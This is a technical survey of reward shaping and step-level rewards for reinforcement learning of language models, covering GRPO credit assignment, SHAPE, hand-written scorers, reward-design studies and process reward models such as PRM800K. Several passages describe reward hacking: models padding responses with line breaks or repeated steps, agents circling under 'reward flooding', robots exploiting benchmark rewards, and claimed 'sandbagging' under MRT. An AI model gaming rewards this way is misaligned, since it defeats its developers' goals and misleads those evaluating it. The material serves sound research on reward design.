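Because of this growth, each partial solution has only one possible history, so any step reward can be expressed as a change in potential. With γ = 1, let Φ(s) be the sum of the step rewards so far. Each new step reward then equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The plain bonus also fits the formula, with a potential of 0.25 for each correct line written. It favours padding only because the potential does not return to zero when the attempt ends. For text, then, using the formula F is a safeguard only if the final potential is zero.

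The effect of shaping also depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit.

Ordinary GRPO adds up a solution's rewards, which cancels the intermediate potentials, and gives every token the same advantage. All attempts in a group start from the same question, so subtracting the group average also removes Φ(s₀). If the final potential is zero, training is identical to training on the outcome reward, and computing the potentials is wasted work. Otherwise, the shaping only adds a bonus for the finished solution.

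If each step is credited with **all rewards from that step onward**, the sum telescopes to R − Φ(s), where R is the outcome reward and s is the state before the step. The lines of the direct solution get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and those of the failed one get 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75. The potential acts as a baseline, so a success counts for more from an unpromising state. Subtracting the potential leaves the average update unchanged, and reduces noise if the potential is close to the true chance of success. But the correct lines of a failed solution still get no positive credit.

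The step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* sums rewards this way, but it first subtracts the group's mean step reward from each step's reward. Solutions with more steps have the mean subtracted more times, so the sum depends on length and the cancellation is no longer exact.

**Crediting each step with only its own reward** gives the correct lines of the failed solution +0.25 each and the slip −0.75, which is what people usually want from a step reward. However, the guarantee covers totals, and this method ignores everything that happens after the step. Suppose a judge gives a potential of 0.8 to the equation with the prices swapped and 0.5 to the correct one. The swapped equation earns 0.55 and the correct one 0.25, so training favours the mistake, and the offsetting penalty falls on later lines. This method is safe if the potential is the policy's own chance of success, since the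 average change in potential is then the step's advantage.

### Credit for failed solutions

Exact invariance limits what a model can learn from failures. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they all get the same total shaped reward, whether they contain three correct lines or none, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. A scheme that ranks failed attempts by their total reward must leave them some credit, as progressive point matching does, but this risks favouring a policy that never finishes.

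Shaping can still help an algorithm that stores estimates of future reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimates of Q(s, a) include the potential. The potential is therefore a head start, which experience gradually corrects. (Devlin and Kudenko show that this equivalence breaks down if the potentials change during training.)

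PPO's value model can play a similar role. Early in training, it doesn't yet predict that the credit given during a failed attempt will be subtracted at the end. If the algorithm relies on the value model's predictions, correct steps can therefore get positive credit at first, which fades as the predictions improve. GRPO has no value model, so it doesn't provide this early credit.

The ideal potential would be V*(s), the expected reward from state s under the best possible policy. The best step from any state would then earn 0 on average, and a mistake would bring an immediate penalty. Ng and colleagues suggested this choice, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that computing V* requires the solution that training is supposed to find. The paper instead uses the learner's current estimate of the value.

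### A bonus for well-organised reasoning

Several recent papers on language models invoke the invariance theorem for methods that don't meet its conditions. One is by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They trained a model to score a whole reasoning chain for sound steps, clear organisation and lack of repetition. The training data were 103,000 pairs of chains, all with right answers, and another language model had judged which chain in each pair was better. They then used GRPO with the reward

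r = R · (1 − α + α · q),

where R is the outcome reward, q is the quality score on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that this reward preserves the set of best policies. Their proof uses a potential equal to the quality score if the final answer is right, and zero otherwise. This breaks two of the conditions, because the text of a half-finished solution doesn't determine whether its final answer will be right, and the potential of a correct solution isn't zero at the end. In their derivation, the intermediate terms cancel and leave a quality bonus for the finished solution.

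This bonus changes the goal. Two policies that always answer correctly earn the same outcome reward, but with the bonus, the one with the higher quality score earns more. There is still a weaker guarantee that a policy able to write any solution would earn the most reward by always writing the highest-scoring correct one.

Real models don't have such control, and for them the new reward can favour a less accurate policy. For example, a policy that is always right but has a quality score of 0.1 averages a reward of 0.82, while one that is right 90% of the time with a score of 0.95 averages 0.89. The risk is limited because a right answer always earns at least 0.8, so a less accurate policy can earn more only if its accuracy is more than 80% of the other's.

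In the experiments, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% with the outcome reward to 24.2% with the quality bonus for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 44.0% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The bonus lets GRPO distinguish between attempts when every attempt in a group is right, which may explain part of the gain. It doesn't help when every attempt is wrong.

### SHAPE: a discount that depends on length

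Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, published in April, change the shaping formula on purpose to make reasoning shorter. Their method has four steps:

1. The training program cuts each attempt into 8 or 16 segments, at points where the policy was very uncertain about the next token.
2. At each cut, the program makes the model answer immediately, using at most 16 tokens. It repeats this eight times, and the potential is the share of right answers.
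3. Segment k gets the advantage R + α(γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)), where α is 0.3. The discount γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer.
4. Within a segment, tokens where the policy was more uncertain get a larger share of this advantage.

The discount penalizes long segments. If a long segment has γₖ = 0.9 and raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75, its shaping reward is 0.175 instead of 0.25. If it only repeats earlier work and the potential stays at 0.75, its shaping reward is −0.075. The same repetition at a potential of 0 has a shaping reward of 0, so the model can explore without this penalty at the start of a hard problem.

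Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a varying discount alters the original policy. They consider this desirable, because the outcome reward does not penalize long solutions. They prove instead that every correct attempt earns a higher total reward than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. In the worst case, the potential of a correct attempt falls from 1 to 0, which leaves a total of 1 − α. A wrong attempt can earn at most α, by raising its potential from 0 to 1.

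This result ranks individual attempts, but not fully policies. A policy that is right slightly less often could still earn more on average if its solutions were much shorter. The result also concerns totals, while training credits each segment with its own change in potential. The invariance theorem wouldn't cover this even with a constant discount of 1, because the potential measures the chance of answering correctly immediately, which can be very different from the chance of success after more reasoning.

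The practical results are good. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO accuracy | SHAPE accuracy | GRPO tokens | SHAPE tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | 6,111 | 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | 9,650 | 7,404 |

Discounting too heavily does harm. When Ai and colleagues let the discount factor fall as low as 0.7, the model cut its reasoning short and performance collapsed. They explain that a heavy discount can penalise real progress. At 0.7, raising the potential from 5/8 to 7/8 earns a reward of −0.0125. By their calculation, this can happen when the factor drops below 0.875. Yet accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was only 0.8 percentage points lower with a minimum of 0.8 than with 0.9, so crossing that threshold doesn't by itself cause a collapse.

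They also criticise an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), which gives each segment the advantage R + α(R − Φ(sₖ)). In their view, this encourages "sandbagging", where a model enters unpromising states because recovering from them earns a larger bonus. As evidence, they report late spikes in how often MRT's segments lowered the potential.

However, the formula itself doesn't create this incentive. The potential Φ(sₖ) describes the state before the segment, so it is a baseline for the choice made there. The earlier steps that led to that state have their own baselines, and they gain reward only if they make a right answer more likely. Noisy training could also produce the spikes.

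### Potentials scored by language models

A language model can supply the potentials directly. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose this for agents that move around a simulated environment. One language model divides a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and then opening a door. A language model is then prompted to score how close the agent is to its current subgoal, from 0 to 1, and the potential is proportional to that score. They argue that the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are.

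That claim would hold for a correctly built potential, but their formula uses the same subgoal on both sides. For a step taken under subgoal g, the reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). When the agent completes g and moves on to g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′), which doesn't cancel the earlier γΦ(s′, g). Suppose the agent has just picked up the key and scores 1 on that subgoal, but only 0.2 on opening the door. With a discount close to 1, it keeps a bonus of about 0.8 for switching. If the planner later issues a similar subgoal again, the agent may be able to collect the bonus repeatedly, much as in the bicycle example. Using the new subgoal for the arrival state, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would fix this.

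The final potential isn't zero either. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a problem with three states and found the same best policy under four sets of potentials. In one set, every potential was 1, and the value of the starting state fell from 0.9 to 0.71. With a final potential of zero, it would have fallen to −0.1. The problem has only one ending and no changes of subgoal, so it can't expose either weakness. In their one reinforcement learning experiment, they switched shaping off because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether these potentials speed up learning.

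*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a related method that does meet the conditions. A model that reads both images and text compares pairs of images from a simulated robot task and picks the one closer to a goal described in words. A second model learns a potential from these choices. The potential is zero at the end of an attempt and stays below 0.9 elsewhere, while reaching the goal earns 1. The last step to the goal is therefore always worth more than 0.1, even after the accumulated potential is subtracted. When the potential changes, the program recomputes the stored shaping rewards so that each is a difference between two values from the same version of the potential.

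Because the guarantee doesn't depend on accurate potentials, Müller and Kudenko could use small models for the comparisons. These models made more labelling errors but still sped up learning. A potential normally requires expert knowledge and substantial engineering for each task. Their method avoids most of this work by using a short description of the goal and images of the environment.

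## Writing step rewards by hand

A developer can produce step rewards by writing a program that checks a solution for particular results and gives a fixed reward for each. The program takes little compute, gives the same text the same score every time, and doesn't need a second model. But the developer has to foresee what good solutions look like, and redo most of that work for each new kind of problem.

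### A scorer for the pens problem

Suppose the program checks for the four lines of the direct solution: p + n = 7, 3p + 5n = 27, 21 + 2n = 27 and n = 3. It reads a solution line by line and gives 0.2 for each of the first three equations and 1 for the answer. The direct solution gets 1.6. Solution B, which has three correct lines but ends with n = 6, gets 0.6.

Even this small program needs a rule for what counts as a match. The simplest rule requires identical text. A more lenient one uses algebra software to check whether a line has the same solutions as an expected equation. The program could also substitute the true values, p = 4 and n = 3, and accept any line that is then true.

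| Line in the solution | Exact text | Same solutions as an expected equation | True for p = 4, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n + p = 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2n = 6 | No | Yes, as both 21 + 2n = 27 and n = 3 | Yes |
| 35 − 2p = 27 | No | No | Yes |
| 7 = 7 | No | No | Yes |
| 5p + 3n = 27 (prices swapped) | No | No | No |

Exact comparison is too strict because it rejects a harmless change of order. Comparing solutions fixes that, but it treats 21 + 2n = 27 as equivalent to the final answer, since each step in solving an equation keeps the same solution. It also rejects 35 − 2p = 27, the line a solver gets by eliminating n instead of p. Substituting the correct values accepts that line, but also accepts 7 = 7. All of these rules fail if the solver calls the unknowns x and y, unless the program works out which letter stands for which item.

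A similar choice arises when a model translates mathematics into a formal language. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if an automatic check finds the model's statement equivalent to a reference statement, and 0 otherwise. A correct translation therefore receives 0 if the check does not detect the equivalence.

The designer also has to choose how much each step earns, because the problem doesn't determine the amounts. If each equation earned 0.5 instead of 0.2, Solution B would earn 1.5 for a wrong answer, more than the 1 for a right answer with no work shown. Published rewards also leave such numbers to tuning. *Two-way Evidence self-Alignment based Dual-Gated Reasoning Enhancement* (2025), for example, adds up rule-based checks on a response's format, the order of its steps and its internal consistency, each with an adjustable weight.

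If a wrong equation carries no penalty, the model can write both versions of the price equation and get credit for the right one. With a penalty of 0.2, a model that gets the price equation right less than half the time scores higher by leaving it out. The penalty also applies when a model writes the swapped version and then corrects it, even though most developers would want to keep that behaviour.

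The program also needs a rule for repeated equations. Rewarding every occurrence encourages repetition, but rewarding only the first can leave the answer with no reward. The same-solutions test treats 21 + 2n = 27 and n = 3 as the same equation, so n = 3 earns nothing if an earlier line has already earned the reward. The answer therefore needs a special rule, such as accepting it only in the form "n = number".

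### Where one step ends

The scorer so far treats each line as a step, which works only if the model writes one equation per line. If the model writes all four equations in one sentence, the scorer finds no match because it compares whole lines.

*TRACES* (2026) lists the main ways researchers divide reasoning into steps: by token, sentence or paragraph, at special markers that the model inserts on request, at points where the model is uncertain about the next token, or by asking a model to split it. It finds no consensus on what a step is. DeepSeek trained its R1 model without step rewards partly because steps are hard to define.

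Blank lines are a popular step boundary because many models already put them between thoughts. *ETR* (2026) and *SmartThinker* (2025) both use them, though *SmartThinker* acknowledges that it did not test how other step sizes would affect training. But the model being trained controls where the blank lines go. *InfoDensity* (2026) used blank lines to analyse existing solutions but switched to chunks of 50 tokens for training, because models format their output irregularly while exploring. If each step can earn credit, the model can also gain by splitting one step into several.

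Splitting the reasoning into chunks with a fixed token budget is harder to manipulate, but it can cut an equation in half. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reduces this problem by moving each cut to the next line break. A chunk can still contain a correct equation and a wrong one, which then get the same score.

Other methods look for signs of a change in the reasoning. Some split at words such as "Wait" and "But". *RREDCoT* (2026) argues that these words reflect how people think about reasoning and may not mark the best places to assign credit. It also criticises splitting wherever the model is uncertain about the next token, since the model may only be choosing between two synonyms. Its method splits at generic markers such as line breaks, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the least uncertainty until it reaches a chosen number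 of segments.

In a dialogue or a task with tools, each turn provides a natural boundary, because the model stops and waits for a reply. But turns can be very uneven, with a single search query in one and a whole derivation in the next.

Step boundaries matter only when the training algorithm gives different parts of a solution different advantages. Ordinary GRPO needs only a total score for each solution. A scorer can compute that total by searching the entire text for expected equations and adding up the credit, without dividing the text into steps.

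### A correct solution with none of the expected equations

The scorer undervalues a simpler solution that skips the algebra. If all seven items were pens, they would cost 21, and dividing the remaining 6 by the price difference of 2 gives 3 notebooks. This solution contains none of the three expected equations, so it earns 1, while the direct solution earns 1.6. In a GRPO group with three direct solutions and this one, the mean reward is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the simpler solution gets an advantage of −1.73. Training would make a correct method less likely because the scorer's author didn't think of it.

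Progressive point matching handles this case by giving full credit to any attempt that reaches the answer, but that doesn't help attempts that fall short. If the model finds that 6 is left over and then divides by the wrong number, it earns nothing for two useful steps, while Solution B still earns 0.6.

The author could add a second list of expected results (21, 6 and 2). But another solver might try one notebook, then two, then three, and get total costs of 23, 25 and 27. That route needs its own list, and the program also needs a rule for solutions that switch routes halfway. An author can manage this for one problem but not for the thousands in a training set. With a rubric, a grader can accept any valid route, but this takes judgement that the matching program doesn't have.

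### What a program can check in other tasks

The pens scorer relies on equations, and other tasks have different intermediate results.

| Task | Checkable intermediate result | What someone must supply | Where the check misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | An expected equation | A list for each route | A valid route may contain none of the equations |
| Code | The share of tests passed | Tests | A nearly correct program may pass none |
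| Formal proof | A proved lemma or closed subgoal | A formal statement and a choice of useful lemmas | A good move may replace one subgoal with two |
| Tool use | A milestone, such as finding an order | Access to a log or database | The agent may not need that milestone |
| Chart reading | The data behind the chart | The true data table | A small misreading counts as a wrong entry |

For coding tasks, the score covers only the finished program and depends on the mix of tests. For example, a sorting function that returns its input unchanged passes every test whose list is already sorted.

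In a formal proof, a proof assistant (a program that verifies mathematical arguments) can check with certainty whether each step is valid, but not whether it helps. If every valid step earned credit, a model could collect it by proving trivial facts, so someone has to decide which lemmas matter. Counting the remaining subgoals doesn't avoid that decision, because the count can rise when the proof makes progress. For example, a proof by induction replaces one subgoal with two.

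Suppose a tool-using agent has to refund an order. A developer might reward it for looking up the order, checking the refund policy and issuing the payment. If the customer has already supplied the order details, the lookup is unnecessary, but the reward still encourages it. Checking the final state of the database instead lets the agent complete the task in more ways, but loses most of the step-level information.

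Hand-written step rewards work best when each position has exactly one right result, which is rare in reasoning problems. *SAPO* (2026) studies a system that recommends products, each identified by a fixed sequence of codes. The system reasons before each code and earns a fixed amount for every code that matches the target. If some policy can always produce the whole sequence, this reward has the same best policies as a reward for an exact match. The developer doesn't need to consider alternative routes, because the target sequence defines the task.

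### Reading charts

Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, built a more elaborate reward by hand. They trained small models that read both images and text to answer questions about charts. Before answering, the model has to name the type of chart, reconstruct the data table behind it and explain its reasoning in steps. The total reward is

R = (format + length + answer) + 0.5 · (chart type + table) + similarity.

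Format, length, answer and chart type earn up to 1 each. The table earns the share of correct column headings, plus the share of correct cells, plus 0.5 if a program can read it. A perfect table is worth 1.25 after weighting, and a right answer is worth 1. The scorer compares table cells exactly but accepts a numerical answer that is slightly off. A model that reads a bar as 49.9 instead of 50 could lose credit for the cell but still get full credit for the answer.

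The similarity term uses a small model that turns text into vectors to compare the model's reasoning with a reference explanation. It compares the first three steps one by one and the rest as a whole, and contributes at most 2 to the reward. A much larger model that was given the right answers wrote the reference explanations, which two people then checked. The term doesn't rely on a list of exact phrases, but it still favours solutions that resemble the reference.

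The length reward originally gave full credit to responses of 150 to 400 tokens and none to responses outside that range. Early in training, some models reached the target by writing line breaks or repeating the same step. Sinha and colleagues report that this could make training collapse, after which the model never recovered. They changed the reward to give half credit at 100 tokens, so that the model could lengthen its responses gradually, and no credit if it wrote more than five line breaks in a row. Neither change detects repeated steps directly, and a model could get around the second by putting a word between runs of line breaks.

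They also made it easier for the model to start learning tables by giving it an extra 0.5 reward for including the labels "columns" and "rows". A developer working on a different task would have to find a different set of such adjustments.

The extra rewards improved accuracy. The table shows results in per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model. EvoChart and ChartBench contain charts unlike those in training.

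| Model | ChartQA | EvoChart | ChartBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 82.0 | 48.7 | 66.0 |
| Untrained, with the reasoning format | 73.1 | 29.6 | 51.2 |
| Trained on format, length and answer | 76.7 | 38.9 | 48.1 |
| With chart type and table added | 81.8 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| With similarity added as well | 84.6 | 53.4 | 68.3 |

Most of the improvement over the basic reward came from adding rewards for chart type and table. But the fully trained model made more errors in its tables than the untrained model did with the same reasoning format on four of the five datasets with reported table errors. On EvoChart, the table error rose from 0.99 to 1.22 even as answer accuracy rose by almost 24 percentage points. More accurate tables therefore can't explain most of the gain. The table reward may have helped in another way, such as by distinguishing between attempts with the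 same answer score.

### How people design rewards

Studies of rewards for driving and games suggest that experienced designers often make basic mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving programs with reinforcement learning. In 13, the reward clearly included guidance about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Such rewards encourage habits that are usually good, but a driver sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

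They then compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. The parked car should obviously score higher, but seven of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate totals favoured the crash. This can happen when credit for progress outweighs the penalty for failure. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash. If it crashes after 500 metres, it still finishes with 400 points, while the parked car has none.

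Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before its average score fell to that of a parked car. Under even the strictest of the nine functions, that rate was about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Lenient penalties could be defended on the grounds that a harsh one may teach a beginner not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it during training, without making the goal itself lenient.

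With 0.2 per equation, the pens scorer passes the ranking test, because the correct solution without algebra earns 1 and the failed Solution B earns 0.6. It does less well on the other test. A policy that always writes the three expected equations but gets the answer right only 40% of the time averages 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, the same as a policy that always gets the right answer without algebra.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a metric of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. The result is only as reliable as the preferences the person provides.

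All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained a policy, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a simple game in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of time steps on which it isn't hungry. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could use the score itself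 as the reward, and every available algorithm could learn from it.

Even so, 97% of the participants added guidance. For 53%, the final reward failed to represent the task, because in at least one layout of the grid, the policy that earned the most reward did not get the best score. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink forever, because 0.3 on every time step adds up, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible.

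Booth and colleagues trace most of these failures to how participants thought about rewards. In their comments, 83% judged how good each state was on its own, and only 30% considered how rewards would accumulate. Someone writing a step scorer can easily make the same mistake by asking how good each line is, even though training may maximise the sum over all the lines.

Trial and error also tends to fit a reward to one training setup. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the resulting scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings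 was only 0.07.

These figures come from one game, and none of the participants trained a language model. One reason to expect similar sensitivity with text is that the same step scores produce different updates depending on whether an algorithm adds them up or credits each step separately. But Sinha and colleagues report that small changes to their weights made little difference.

### Reward code written by language models

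Language models can write reward programs much faster than people can. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods, describes two early systems from 2024, Eureka and Text2Reward. Eureka gives a language model the task description and a simulated environment's source code. The model writes several reward programs, the system trains a policy with each, and the model revises the best one based on how its components behaved. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the best of eight programs led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. Text2Reward also generates reward programs but relies on written feedback from people to improve them.

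These systems automate trial and error, so they still need a good measure of success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that rewards from such systems typically do much better than human-written ones on benchmarks. Two of its authors also watched videos of the trained policies. On a benchmark of humanoid robots, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the standard reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts could earn about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which shows the benchmark's own reward was at fault. In another task, a simulated robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

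Only four of the 30 design choices tested for the search gave a clear benefit, among them summarising the feedback and keeping a short history of earlier attempts. The search also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate reward requires a training run. This is practical for a small simulated robot but much less so for a large language model.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why model-written rewards fail. The experiments used small grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The usual reward arrives only at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote additional rewards from a description of the task, and the table gives the agents' average success rates.

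| Task | No added reward | Written once by the model | Revised by the model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Results on DoorKey varied widely around the single-attempt average. Agents trained with some reward functions solved the task, while those trained with others failed almost completely. The most damaging fault was what Wang and colleagues call "reward flooding". One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. Other functions contained mistakes about the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to have an effect.

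Wang and colleagues let the language model revise its reward function up to three times before the main training run. Before each revision, they trained an agent with the function for 500 attempts. If the agent earned a high reward but rarely reached the goal, their program sent the model a warning that the reward might be accumulating without progress.

Better instructions explain much of the apparent gain from revision. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, without a description of common failures, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common failures raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%, and the difference between this version and the full method was not statistically clear. Wang and colleagues also compared revision with a single attempt using the same detailed instructions, across three language models and two tasks. None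 of the six comparisons showed a clear benefit from revision after correction for multiple tests. Giving the model a complete description of the environment eliminated the coding errors that their checks could detect.

A language model can also supply the subgoals, which a standard formula then turns into rewards. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked models for plans such as "pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal", and set the potential to the number of subgoals completed, which made learning faster. But when they asked for individual movements without checking them, the plans consistently failed to reach the goal and were no use for shaping. They wrote a verifier that rejects impossible actions and prompts the model to choose again. The verifier has to include the rules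 of the environment, so some of the work is still done by hand.

Even correct instructions can slow learning if the program that matches behaviour to them also rewards behaviour that doesn't follow them. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tested this in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Their agents received written instructions for crossing a room and earned a reward for following them. The baseline agent had no instructions but earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Huang and colleagues measured learning by the average number of successes per attempt over all of training.

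| Added to the baseline | Learning score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.550 |
| Reward for exact matches, in order | 0.608 |
| Reward for partial matches too, in order | 0.183 |
| Reward for partial matches, in any order | 0.051 |
| Reward from a trained matching model | 0.069 |

A simulated matcher produced the middle three results, so they show the effect of the rules without the errors of a real model. Exact matching helped slightly at most, and partial matching did serious harm. When the matcher ignored order, the agent kept trying to follow the last instruction, to walk left to the door, without first getting the key. A scorer that accepts the pens equations in any order has the same weakness, since it rewards 21 + 2n = 27 even if the model hasn't derived it.

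The baseline agent also found a route that wasn't in the instructions, jumping off a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder. As with the pens problem, a list of approved steps left out a valid solution.

These results depend on a baseline that explores well. Without the bonus for unfamiliar states, the agent failed in every room. Adding exact matching then raised its learning score to 0.287. Ordinary GRPO has no such bonus, so a language model that never solves a problem may gain more from step rewards than Huang and colleagues' baseline did, provided the matching is accurate.

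## Grading whether each step is correct

People can recognise a valid step without a list of expected equations, but human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers first used human judgements to train grading models. More recently, they have asked language models to grade solutions against written criteria.

### Human feedback on grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison of step and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered wrong. The reasoning error is the share of right answers whose solutions had at least one step that human graders marked wrong.

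Some versions of the model learned by imitating human-written solutions, which is a form of step feedback, while others learned only from whether their own answers were right. Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to score solutions, one on final answers and one on human step labels. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

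| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with answer-trained reward model | Same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with answer-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
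| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, step feedback and final-answer feedback gave similar final-answer errors, but training on final answers alone led to far more faulty reasoning. The reward model trained only on final answers closed much of that gap. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, while the final-answer labels it had learned from matched them 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They conclude that low reasoning error requires step feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

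The reasoning error rates are imprecise because graders often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if a step counted as wrong only when both graders said so, and 22.8% if one was enough. The answer-trained reward model may do worse in subjects where faulty reasoning leads to the right result more often.

### PRM800K

The step-trained reward model learned from only 9,856 step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 for the harder MATH problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

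A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, with one step per line. Labellers saw the right answer but not a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one route. Before the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and further test questions appeared as they worked.

Most of the labels came from ten rounds of collection. In each round, the current reward model scored many solutions, and labellers received the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. Each of these had to contain at least one step that the model had scored incorrectly. The researchers then retrained the model on the new labels. In a smaller simulation, labels for solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels for solutions chosen at random.

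The final reward model chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It beat a majority vote and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority vote.

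The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both kinds of training. The large step-trained model provided the labels instead of humans, and step labels still worked better.

However, they did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions, so their results show only that step labels can produce a reward model that is better at judging finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues did test whether training with such a reward model produces a better solver, using easier problems and far fewer labels. They found that reward models trained on step labels and those trained on final answers produced almost equally good solvers.

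PRM800K contains about 67 usable labels per problem. The researchers collected nearly 1.09 million labels but excluded about a quarter from training, including quality-control labels and labels on solutions that labellers could not finish. Collection was too expensive to repeat at full scale with other ways of choosing which solutions to label.

In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so the labels don't show whether the model later corrected itself or had a good idea. Only about 14% of the solutions end with the right answer, so there are few examples of bad reasoning that still reaches it. All the solutions came from a single model.

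### How a process reward model learns from labels

A process reward model is usually a language model trained to predict labels. In Lightman and colleagues' version, the input is the problem and the solution up to the end of a step. The target is one extra token that stands for the human label: positive, negative or neutral. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σₖ log q(yₖ | x, s₁, …, sₖ),

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₖ are the steps so far, yₖ is the human label for step k, and q is the probability the model gives to that label.

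For Solution B of the pens problem, the labels are positive, positive, positive and negative. If the model gives these labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is about 0.94. More than half of that comes from the last line, where the correct label has the lowest probability.

After training, the model can score every step in a single pass over the solution. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is acceptable. For Solution B, that gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.26.

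A reward model trained on final answers can use the same architecture, but every position in a solution gets the same target. All four lines of Solution B would count as incorrect, and the model would have to learn from many other solutions that the first three are usually fine. Many later process reward models keep step-level targets but get them from rollouts instead of human labels.

### Testing whether a grader finds the first error

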